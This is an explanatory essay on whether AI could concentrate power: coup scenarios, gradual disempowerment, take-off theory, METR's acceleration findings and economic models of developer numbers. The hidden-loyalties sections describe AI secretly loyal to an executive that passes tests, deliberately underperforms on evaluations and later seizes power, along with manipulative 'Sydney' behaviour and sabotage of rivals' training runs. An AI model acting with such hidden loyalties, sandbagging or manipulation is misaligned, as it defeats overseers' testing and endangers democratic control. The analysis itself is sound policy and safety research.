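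Developers have more influence before they deliver an AI than after. They can refuse to build one that ranks one person above the law and write that refusal into their contracts, which a government can't change on its own. But a competitor with fewer scruples may then take the contract.

A rival abroad may even make such a coup more likely. Forethought expects military competition to push armed forces to deploy autonomous systems quickly, and people may dismiss the risk of a coup as speculative when a foreign threat seems immediate.

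### Hidden loyalties

An AI could appear to serve the army while secretly serving someone else. Forethought thinks this would most likely be an executive at a leading AI company. In its scenario, the chief executive replaces employees with AI systems that obey him and instructs them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation passes the loyalty on to the successors it designs, and the army eventually buys systems that these successors helped develop. The army tests the systems carefully, but they behave well until he gives the order.

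In the report's longest illustration, set in 2030, the US government has merged all frontier AI development into one project under a scientist called Nathan Reeves. Fearing that the Pentagon will turn his technology into a weapon, Reeves secretly makes every new system loyal to him. No other organisation has AI good enough to discover this. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House.

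Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", demonstration models that hide their aims until they can act on them. Forethought concedes that such deception was basic and easy to detect in 2025, and thinks that inserting a hidden loyalty into a prominent model would have taken so much technical work that somebody would very probably have noticed. The scenario therefore depends on AI taking over AI research, which would remove most of the people who could notice. It also depends on inspectors failing to keep up with better ways of hiding loyalties, though Forethought accepts that detection methods will improve too.

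When several developers have similar capabilities, their AI systems can monitor each other where a betrayal would do the most damage. But a developer that is far ahead may be the only organisation with enough expertise to inspect its own AI, and the AI doing the inspection may have the same hidden loyalty as the one being inspected.

Inspectors need access as well as a capable AI. Forethought wants them to see the inside of the model under inspection, its training data and, ideally, the code that produced it. A company has good reason to keep all of these from a competitor. Independent auditors could use one company's AI to examine another's, but only if both companies agreed or the law required them to.

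Buying from several suppliers can also give less protection than it seems to. If three robot manufacturers use the same developer's AI, their robots could all have the same hidden loyalty. Even if the suppliers are independent, a plotter doesn't need the whole army. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. To stop such a coup, the remaining robots would have to be loyal to the constitution and ready to fight.

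### Exclusive access to the strongest AI

Plotters with much better AI than everyone else might be able to gain military force without any existing authority over the army. Forethought describes two ways to do this. The plotters could hack the army's autonomous weapons, disabling some and taking command of the rest. Or they could build their own army, which until now has required so many people that keeping it secret was practically impossible.

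In its illustration of the second route, a company automates all its own work, raises trillions of dollars and builds factories full of general-purpose robots. The government tries to break it up as a monopoly. The chief executive responds by ordering the robots to make thousands of tiny drones, which attack key military and government officials.

A head of state could also use AI more quietly, by asking for advice on winning elections, exploiting legal loopholes and weakening the courts one step at a time. In another scenario, several companies sell AI strategic advice to the armed forces, and most officers use the best system. A few officers with access to the best hacking tools break into that system and make it tell everyone that a coup is under way, has broad support and has already succeeded. The rest of the military puts up no serious opposition. The coup succeeds despite competition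 among suppliers because most officers had good reason to choose the same one.

A rival makes the most difference in this scenario, because it takes away the advantage the plan depends on. If a second developer's AI is just as good at hacking, defenders can use it to find and fix the same weaknesses. If a second developer can design equally advanced weapons, the first can't count on surprising everyone with weapons they can't counter.

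But access can be exclusive within a company as well as between companies. Executives may keep the most dangerous abilities from the public and most of their staff while demanding unrestricted access for themselves. If two equally capable companies were run this way, two people could attempt a coup. They could work together, or each might restrain the other, but only if they knew what the other was doing. When Forethought published its report in April 2025, no rule required companies to disclose the abilities of models they used only internally.

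Cotra suggests a remedy that doesn't depend on companies having equally capable AI. Governments could require every company to sell any model it uses internally, and to train its models to obey the law rather than the company. A third party would check compliance with both rules. The first rule would let anyone who could pay use the leading company's best AI, including people who want to defend themselves against that company. It would also give them access to whatever hacking or weapons skills the model has. For that reason, Forethought proposes sharing strategic abilities widely, giving hacking abilities first to the people who secure critical systems, and keeping military abilities under the supervision of several government bodies.

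### An autocracy overtakes the democracies

These coups take place within one country, but Forethought thinks that very rapid progress in AI might let the leading country dominate all the others. Davidson and colleagues suggest that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to stage a coup in that country first. If the leading country is already an autocracy, its ruler would not need a coup.

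The ruler would still have to control the people who build and run the AI. Gunitsky's two methods, closer monitoring and replacement, might make that easier. However, *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, finds that existing AI tools give authoritarian leaders scale, speed and efficiency, but also help citizens to organise and make it harder for rulers to hide corruption. That evidence comes from a period when citizens can obtain capable AI themselves, and it would be less reassuring if the state had AI far beyond anything its citizens could use.

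In this scenario, where the rivals are located matters more than how many there are. If ten companies were under an autocrat's authority, all of them would supply him. A single developer of equal strength in a democracy, with enough compute, would deny him the lead he needs. People who favour one national project can therefore also appeal to this scenario, since they care whether the democracies as a whole keep up, not how many companies they have.

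A democracy that tries to keep up with a foreign autocrat also risks a coup at home. Fear of the autocrat gives its leader a strong argument for deploying military AI quickly and under personal command, and those conditions could let the leader seize power with AI systems loyal to them.

### Losing influence without a seizure of power

Elections could also continue but decide little. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, describes a future in which voters elect whoever offers them the nicest material benefits, and go along with the system because they are getting rich. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people hear and believe. Hadshar doubts that today's checks and balances, which developed over centuries and work at human speed, would be enough against AI workforces that act far faster.

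Rival companies would not necessarily prevent an oligarchy, because their owners could be the oligarchs. They might compete hard for customers and still agree to keep the public out of important decisions. Giving everyone access to AI might not be enough either. Stead and Hobbs include a case in which a developer makes its systems widely available but captures nearly all the economic gain.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how humans could lose control without oligarchs or an AI that plans to take it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this kind of loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents, whereas in the overlord story a single AI takes control deliberately.

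Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today, partly because people steer them deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The researchers think it matters more that these systems can't run without people. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US GDP, and about 60 percent of GDP has gone to labour for over a century. Firms therefore have to satisfy customers, most of whom get their money by working. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and the researchers argue that this need encouraged states to provide public education and extend political rights.

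If AI does the same work better and more cheaply, people lose both economic and political influence. Wages fall and strikes become less effective. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little financial reason to keep its citizens content. A loss in one area makes it harder to resist losses in the other, because companies that profit from automation can use the money to influence politicians and public opinion.

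Culture also changes, because AI systems could keep a harmful ideology in circulation even without enough living people to support it. Until now, such ideologies have needed that support, which limited how destructive they could become.

In the milder version, people stay comfortable but make fewer and fewer decisions. In the severe version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy looks rich by the usual measures.

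Competition drives this process. A company that has people closely supervise its AI makes decisions more slowly than one that doesn't, and may lose its business as a result. Another equally good developer would make AI labour cheaper and increase the pressure to use it. If that developer sold products designed to keep people in charge, customers who bought them would be at a disadvantage. A monopolist could go slowly, though nothing would oblige it to.

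Having several developers does not guarantee that their AIs will behave differently. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as a volatile and manipulative character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, and those posts ended up in the training data for later models. According to Kulveit and colleagues, a few lines of prompting were enough to make Llama 3.1 405B, a model from another company, behave in a similar way. The harm was small, but the episode shows that a habit can pass from one company's AI to another's without anybody intending it.

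*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios assume AI progress continues uninterrupted even as people steadily lose influence. This objection seems fair, since a country with mass unemployment and falling consumer demand might well stop paying for more data centres, or elect a government that closed them.

Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. In that scenario, the collapse would be a late warning but hard to miss. The main disagreement is whether people could still act on it. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that handing decisions to AI does not in itself disempower people, because they may keep the right to take those decisions back and the means to replace the system. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose those means as they lose economic importance, but they can't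 test this against history because every past society has depended on human labour.

### An estimate of 23 percent

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, a post for Forethought's newsletter dated 26 November 2026, a writer using the name nonplus estimated the likelihood of different routes to rule by a few people. The estimated overall chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future is about 23 percent, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend.

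In nonplus's estimate, heads of government play a part in more than half of this risk. The two routes that contribute most are an autocratic state pulling ahead of the democracies in AI and the elected leader of a democracy allying with one of the top AI companies. Routes that involve only company leaders add up to about 8 percent.

Control by fewer than 25 people would be a huge change from the present. According to 80,000 Hours, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's GDP and no company earns as much as 1 percent, though almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. The threshold is strict, because a future controlled by two hundred party officials or billionaires would not count towards the 23 percent.

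The method combines gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Breaking a large question into smaller ones lets other people see where they disagree, but it doesn't add evidence, and small differences in the inputs can change the result a lot. Suppose, for example, that a route requires four things to happen and someone gives each a 50 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened. The route then has a probability of about 6 percent. Raising each guess to 60 percent roughly doubles the result, to about 13 percent. nonplus gives wide ranges around the estimates, which is appropriate for numbers produced this way.

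The two assumptions also limit what the 23 percent covers. It is conditional on AI following its controllers' wishes, so it excludes takeovers by misaligned AI and bargains between misaligned AIs. It also excludes any gradual loss of influence that puts nobody in charge. For a reader who thinks there is a 50 percent chance that both assumptions hold, the routes it covers contribute about 12 percentage points of risk, and any risk that reader sees in the other cases is added to that.

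The figure for company leaders is low because a company would have to get past its own government, which can see that the company is becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. In this view, the main barrier to a company seizing power is the state, not other companies. That barrier is gone when the head of government is the one seizing power or is the company's partner.

Both parts of this reasoning are open to challenge. The government may not see the danger, because a secretly loyal model could hide its abilities by deliberately doing badly on tests. Or the government may see the danger but be unable to act. Cotra thinks a company with a lead of a few months could end up with AI so superior that the police and the army would have to rely on that same AI for protection against it. In that case 8 percent would be too low, at least if progress is very fast and the company has no equal.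 A rival of equal strength would then be important, because the government could turn to it for help.

A reader of Cotra's essay objected that governments were much more likely to partly or fully nationalise AI companies, with the executive branch controlling the goals and release timing of the most advanced models. This fits nonplus's view that heads of government pose the greater risk.

Real cases may also be hard to classify as either human or AI rule. Hadshar reports in *New 80k problem profile* that some critics expect most takeovers to involve both people and AI seeking power, which would make human and AI takeovers hard to tell apart at the time. Forethought describes such a case, in which someone stages a successful coup with AI that only appears loyal and later loses power to it. An estimate that assumes reliable AI leaves out that outcome.

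Sienicki and Sienicki decline to give any probability for their own worst case, human extinction, and argue that each step towards a catastrophe needs its own evidence. By that standard, the ranking of the routes deserves more weight than the 23 percent. The ranking rests largely on the easily checked fact that governments already command armies and AI companies don't.

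## Theory: whether a small lead over rivals can become a decisive one

Cotra's warning that a company with a lead of a few months could leave its government dependent on it belongs to a line of argument that began in the 1960s. In its general form, the argument has four premises:

1. AI comes to do most of the work of AI research.
2. Progress then speeds up, because each generation of AI does better or faster research than the last.
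3. A lead of a few months, which used to mean slightly better products, comes to mean far greater capability.
4. The leader can turn that capability into the power to dominate everyone else before any rival catches up.

Even if AI automates AI research, that might not let anyone win control. Rivals might speed up too, and being better at research does not by itself give a developer military power.

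### From Good to Cotra

The statistician I. J. Good published the core of the argument that a small lead can become decisive in 1965. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote little about rival machines.

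In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom treated the speed of an AI system's improvement as the skilled effort that goes into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. Once the AI itself supplies most of the effort, the effort grows with the AI's ability, and progress accelerates unless the difficulty grows as quickly. Bostrom then compared the length of this take-off with the usual gap between competing projects. If the take-off lasted hours or days, two projects would hardly ever go through it at the same time, and the first would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. If it lasted decades, followers would have time to copy the leader. If it lasted months or years, he thought either result was possible.

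Strategists later applied the argument to states. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls this version the "dominance doctrine" and collects statements of it. In one, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that if there is a rapid intelligence explosion, "a lead of mere months could be decisive". In another, Anthropic told potential investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up afterwards. According to Cotra, the leading companies were still within a few months of each other in June 2026, so none was visibly too far ahead to catch.

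Cotra assumes only that some company is a few months ahead at about the time AI becomes as good as people at AI research. If research then accelerates enormously, the company is still a few months ahead, but much more progress fits into those months. She thinks there is a good chance that its AI would become vastly more powerful than its competitors' systems. This depends heavily on how fast the take-off is, but the take-off doesn't have to happen within hours.

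### What a three-month lead is worth

If the leader's capability doubles every D months and a rival follows the same path L months later, the leader is L/D doublings ahead, or a factor of 2^(L/D).

One estimate of D comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. It measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. METR (2026) reported in January that they had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, measured on a different set of tasks. The table shows how far ahead the leader would be at those two doubling times and at two hypothetical ones.

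| Doubling time | One-month lead | Three-month lead | Six-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months (2019–2025) | 1.1 times | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 3.6 months (November 2026) | 1.2 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1 month (hypothetical) | 2 times | 8 times | 64 times |
| Half a month (hypothetical) | 4 times | 64 times | 4,096 times |

In November 2026 the best public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours. At the current rate of progress, a rival three months behind would manage about 15 hours, which gives the leader a useful commercial advantage but little more. If task length doubled every month, the rival would manage less than three and a half hours, and if it doubled every half month, only 25 minutes.

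Task length is a rough stand-in for capability. A model that completes tasks eight times as long is not eight times as powerful in any military sense. The measurements are also imprecise. In January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. Its upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times its central estimate. That is more than the factor of 1.8 that the table gives for a three-month lead at the current speed, so such a lead could be hard to measure.

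The table also uses a fixed doubling time, whereas people who expect a single winner argue that it will fall. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 80 percent as long as the last. A rival three months behind at first trails by a factor of about 1.7. By month 19 the factor is about 74, although the rival is still only three months behind. If instead the easy discoveries run out and each doubling takes 25 percent longer than the last, the gap again starts at about 1.7 but shrinks to 1.3 by month 19. Either case is possible even if AI does all the research.

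Even a very large gap shrinks if progress slows again. Suppose capability doubles six times in three months and progress then returns to its current speed. When the leader finishes this burst, its rival is just beginning it and is behind by a factor of 64. Three months later the rival has finished the burst too, and the factor is back to 1.8, so the leader would have to use its advantage within those three months.

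All these examples assume that both developers follow the same path. A leader with more compute might go faster and lengthen its lead, while a follower that copies the leader could shorten it.

### The case for many winners

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether a small lead in AI could become decisive on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought that one project might find the right design and go from unremarkable to unbeatable before outsiders could react. He argued from evolution that a modest change to a mind can have enormous effects. Human brains are larger than chimpanzee brains but broadly similar in design, yet only humans have been to the moon.

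Hanson replied that a capable mind depends on a great many tools, facts and skills, not a single secret. He argued that these accumulate piece by piece, and that any one project creates only a small share of them and buys or copies the rest. His example was Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory in the 1960s set out to build computer tools that would help people build better computer tools. The laboratory invented the mouse, but improving its own tools never put it far ahead of everyone else, and the rest of the industry absorbed its ideas. Hanson accepted that AI could make the economy grow many times faster, but he expected the growth to be widely shared, because a firm with better AI would trade with other firms and its methods would leak.

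Events since then have partly supported both Hanson and Yudkowsky. Frontier models have needed huge amounts of data and compute, and several companies have reached each level of capability at nearly the same time, which is closer to what Hanson expected. But one general method, applied at increasing scale, has produced models that can write, program and do mathematics. That fits better with Yudkowsky's view that a few design ideas can achieve a great deal.

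Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, questioned whether there would be a single self-improving AI. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) he described AI as a growing collection of services, each of which does a limited job such as translating a text or testing a program. AI can also do the jobs involved in developing new services, so progress could become very fast without any one system rewriting itself. This is a good reply to the idea of an all-purpose machine with a will of its own, but a weaker one to Cotra, because one company could own ten thousand specialised services that are all better than anyone else's.

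In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed case that AI will spread gradually. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into a useful product, and getting people to adopt it, which is usually the slowest step. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. People also have good reasons to go slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor think that intelligence matters less than power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, and that society can limit AI's power.

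Slow adoption is a strong objection to the idea that whoever has the best AI will soon run hospitals, ministries and armies. It is a weaker objection to the claim that AI will speed up AI research, because an AI company adopts its own tools first and needs nobody else's permission, and programmers can check much of the output by running it.

### How followers catch up

A leader's advantage shrinks when rivals learn what it knows. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to build its GPT models. People also take ideas with them when they change jobs, and a group that left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021. A follower can also train its model on the outputs of a better one, which is called distillation, or steal the leader's training methods or model weights.

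Most of these routes depend on the leader publishing papers, selling its best model or employing a lot of people. A company that stopped publishing and kept its best AI for internal use would close off two of these routes. If AI did the research, fewer employees might understand it well enough to be worth hiring away. Hiring would still take months during a rapid take-off, so a new employee's knowledge would be badly out of date on arrival.

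A rival that steals the leader's model weights immediately eliminates the leader's advantage in capability, no matter how fast the leader was progressing. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, expect that if a company soon builds an AI better than the best human researchers, China could probably steal the method used to train it, and perhaps the weights as well. However, a thief with little compute could run only a few copies of the stolen model.

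Compute also limits the leader. AI researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests that matter most are often large and expensive. If training a new generation of models takes three months, a rival three months behind is only one generation behind, however clever the AI that designed the new models. Developers can improve a model more quickly without retraining it, for example by giving it better tools or organising many copies to work together, but nobody knows how much improvement these methods can produce.

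MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that total research effort would jump despite such limits. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, and they estimate that the total thinking done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast. At first this hardly affects the total, because AI contributes so little of it. Once AI contributes as much as people do, the total grows at close to AI's rate. They think this would probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They expect a smaller speed-up in fields such as drug development, where experiments are slow. AI research falls somewhere in between, since its experiments run on computers but can require a great many of them.

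### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best evidence about whether AI is already speeding up AI research. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data, including data on unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The published evidence is an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the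 Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

At 1.9 times the old speed, a three-month lead represents as much progress as a lead of nearly six months did before. This increase matters, but it is far smaller than the factor of 64 in the table.

This estimate is uncertain, because other reasonable analyses of the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old speed. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Earlier Anthropic models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would make the company's acceleration look larger than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. METR examined only one company from the inside, so it can't tell whether Anthropic is pulling away from its rivals or they are all speeding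 up together. A single winner is much more likely if one company is pulling away.

Readers also can't check most of the case, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". So at least one frontier developer believes that its rivals could catch up faster if they had this information, and is trying to prevent that.

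Benchmarks also favour work that a computer can mark. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its researchers judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Choosing what to study next is a large part of research, and if people still have to do it, their pace will limit how fast the rest can go.

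Earlier evidence from Anthropic was harder to interpret. The company's *When AI builds itself* reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers were each merging eight times as much code per day as in earlier years, but said that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that the increase still implied researchers were more than twice as productive, assuming the new code was as good as the old, but some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed.

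### Ten times the work for twice the progress

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that doubling the speed of progress is a bigger achievement than it sounds. Cotra works at METR but was not involved in the Anthropic study.

Her calculation divides progress between two sources, more training compute and better methods that get more out of it. If compute keeps growing at its old rate while the overall rate of progress doubles, better methods must supply all of the extra progress. Methods would then have to improve three times as fast as before if the two sources used to contribute equally, or 2.5 times as fast if methods used to supply two-thirds of the progress.

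Better methods require both researchers' work and compute for experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally and compute is fixed, progress rises with the square root of the work, so improving methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the work. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research goes faster, so Cotra raises her estimate to about ten times the work, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

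Cotra takes this as a sign of how capable the AI has become. A sceptic could point out that, by the same calculation, ten times the work only doubles the speed of progress. Limited compute greatly slows progress in this model, so a follower with more compute can make up for weaker AI. A follower with a quarter of the leader's research labour and four times its compute for experiments would improve its methods as fast as the leader.

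In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026), who also co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, treats METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had expected, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence.

That depends on a loop in which better AI supplies more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces better AI. METR's findings made Davidson much more confident that better AI supplies a lot of research labour, but only slightly more confident that the labour will keep raising total effort when compute is fixed. Progress has roughly doubled without a compute shortage, which rules out economists' strongest claims about bottlenecks, but a shortage could still come later. If it does, each doubling might take longer than the last, and a leader's advantage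 would shrink as it does in the 25 percent example.

### Forecasts for 2027

METR's findings surprised professional forecasters of AI progress. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The AI Futures Project estimates from METR's figures that AI is speeding up progress by about 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive forecast had given a speedup that large by November 2026 a chance of under 4 percent.

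All contributors to the group's update now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027. That means, roughly, that a company would rather have only AIs doing its research than a team of the best human researchers without AI. The contributors see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. A straight-line projection of the recent rate of progress gives a date by the end of 2027, and a projection of the productivity gains that staff report gives mid-2028. The group's full model gives a median of February 2027 if they keep only the simulated histories that match the 1.7 figure for November, and a later date if those histories must also match a slower pace of 1.2 in May.

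The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of them rely on the same study of one company. The group's model also just proved wrong for reasons the group can't yet explain, which makes it an unreliable basis for predicting a date. But the model predicted too little acceleration, which is a reason to worry that today's small leads won't stay harmless.

The forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. In September 2026, while METR was still gathering its evidence, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). A leading developer that slowed down alone would give up its lead, which helps explain why he addressed the whole industry.

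### Whether several AIs would stay several

If no developer gains a decisive lead during the fastest period of progress, several AIs of similar strength might exist afterward. The strongest could still slowly outgrow the others, because more compute brings better research and more revenue to pay for further compute.

Human companies and empires face this temptation too, but they get harder to run as they grow. Departments pursue conflicting goals, officials put their own interests first, and leaders often don't hear bad news. Copies of one AI might share information far faster than people can, and might have no private ambitions. If so, one of the main limits on the growth of human organisations would be weaker for AI.

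An alliance could still hold the strongest AI back. Suppose the leader has 30 percent of all power and seven rivals have 10 percent each. The leader could defeat any one rival but not all seven together. If its power doubles every three months and theirs every four, it will match the seven combined after about 15 months. To stop it, the rivals have to notice the trend, agree that it is dangerous and act together before then. Meanwhile, the leader can offer one of them a separate deal.

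Better computer security would help keep several AIs in existence by making it harder for one to disable the rest. But it protects every AI, including dangerous ones. If the leader were trustworthy and a rival were not, good security would prevent the leader from stopping the rival.

### Capability is not yet power over states

In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer a simple model of when a lead becomes decisive. The leader wins if it can plan and carry out an attack in less time than its lead plus the time its rival needs to build a defence. For example, a leader that is three months ahead and needs six months to attack wins if its rival needs four months to build a defence. If the rival needs only two months, its defence is ready in time.

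The speed of the take-off cancels out in this model because both sides go through it. So a large gap in capability matters only if it makes the attack quicker or the defence slower. Superhuman hacking might do both. In one illustration, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that leads last months while attacks and defences take days. The chance of a single winner is then 92 percent or more, but this result follows almost entirely from those assumptions.

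The model also assumes that some attack would permanently disempower any opponent without a defence in place, and that the rival can't begin its defence until it has advanced AI of its own. Neither assumption fits states well, because nuclear-armed states built their deterrents decades ago, and those don't depend on having the best AI.

According to the dominance doctrine, advanced AI would overcome such deterrents. Amadori and colleagues list the proposed means, including better missile defence, swarms of drones and cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate. Aschenbrenner thinks the advantage would be decisive even against nuclear weapons. But a defence that stopped 95 percent of a thousand warheads would let fifty through, and no leader could test it properly beforehand. Aschenbrenner expects armies without superintelligence to become hopelessly outclassed "within a matter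 of years". A rival only months behind would have its own superintelligence before then, unless the leader had stopped it.

The leader might try to quietly sabotage its rivals' training runs. This would need no factories or soldiers, and it could make a three-month lead permanent. Sabotage is probably the quickest way to turn a lead in AI into dominance, so the rivals' computer security matters as much as how far behind they are.

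A company's own government could also try to stop it by cutting off the electricity to its data centres or sending in the police, but officials might not have long to act. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the last century running ten times as fast, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Outsiders may also miss much of the acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that, apart from one jump, progress had not sped up. The case for a faster trend became much stronger when METR added the company's internal models.

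## Economic models: how many AI developers a market can support

A developer that is three months behind can catch up only if it can afford to keep competing. Training a frontier model costs an enormous amount before any customer pays, but answering one more question costs very little. As the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) explains, the average cost per user therefore falls as a developer gains users. A company with 100 million users can spread its training costs over ten times as many people as a company with 10 million, so it can charge less or spend more on its next model.

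One model can also do many jobs, such as editing text, planning a holiday and looking for errors in computer code (Korinek and Vipra, 2024, *Concentrating Intelligence*). Adapting a model to a new use costs far less than training another one, so a large developer can move cheaply into one industry after another.

The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that AI's high fixed costs and low running costs make it look like a natural monopoly, an industry that one firm can supply more cheaply than two. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that airlines and power plants have the same cost structure and still compete. In their view, whether an industry is a natural monopoly depends on how large the fixed cost is compared with the market.

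### Counting the firms a market can pay for

A simple model of Cournot competition shows how many firms a market can support. Each firm decides how much to produce, and the price is a − bQ, where Q is the firms' total output. Each unit costs c to produce, and each firm pays a fixed cost F to enter.

A firm raises its output until one more unit would add nothing to its profit. If N identical firms all do this, each produces (a − c)/(b(N + 1)), and the price exceeds the running cost by (a − c)/(N + 1). Multiplying the two gives what each firm earns before it pays the fixed cost:

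S/(N + 1)², where S = (a − c)²/b.

S measures the size of the market and doubles when the number of customers doubles. Firms keep entering as long as their earnings cover the fixed cost F, so the number of firms, N, is about √(S/F) − 1.

If S is 36 times F, the market supports five firms, each of which just breaks even. A sixth would reduce each firm's earnings to S/49, which covers only 73 percent of the fixed cost. If F quadruples while S stays the same, the market supports only two firms. If S then quadruples too, the market supports five again. Supporting ten firms instead of five requires a market more than three times as large.

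Competitive prices require far fewer firms than that. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) finds, in a similar model, that most of the change comes between a monopoly and a small oligopoly, and little between ten firms and twenty-five. In the model above, a single firm charges (a − c)/2 above its running cost, five firms charge (a − c)/6, and ten charge (a − c)/11. A competition regulator might reasonably be content with five firms, but the model doesn't cover whether four of them could stop the fifth from taking control.

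The model also assumes fairly gentle competition. Korinek and Vipra reported in 2024 that prices at the leading developers barely covered the cost of running the models. That is close to a price war in which firms undercut each other until nobody earns anything towards the fixed cost. In such a price war, even two firms with identical products couldn't recover their training costs, and only one would survive. Fierce competition can therefore reduce the number of developers over time. Korinek and Vipra compare the situation with the early days of digital platforms, when many companies lost money for years in the hope of being among the few survivors that would earn monopoly profits.

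Differences between products can help a market support more than one AI developer. Goldstein and Salib note that some users find Claude's personality less frustrating than ChatGPT's, while ChatGPT may solve a mathematical problem that Claude can't. Customers may keep paying for both, even if one is better on average.

### When firms choose how much to spend

So far, technology has determined the fixed cost F, as with the cost of the smallest workable factory. But firms often decide how much to spend on research or advertising. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton showed that when a market grows, having the best product becomes more valuable, so existing firms spend more on quality. A newcomer has to match that spending. The fixed cost therefore rises with the market, and growth need not bring in more firms.

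*Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare* (Ford and Stern, 2011) gives an example in which the number of firms rises to just over three as the market grows to a size of about 1,000. Beyond that size, firms begin to compete on quality and their number slowly falls. Sutton's equations imply that the number of firms in this example levels off at about 2.6, however large the market becomes.

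The number of firms that a very large market can support depends on how expensive it is to improve quality. This number, N, satisfies N + 1/N = 2 + γ/2, where γ is the percentage by which spending must rise to improve quality by one percent. Ford and Stern use a γ of 2, so doubling quality takes four times the spending. If it took a hundred times the spending, the market would support about five firms, and if it took a thousand times, nearly seven. When extra spending improves quality only slightly, no firm gains much by outspending the others, so more of them can coexist.

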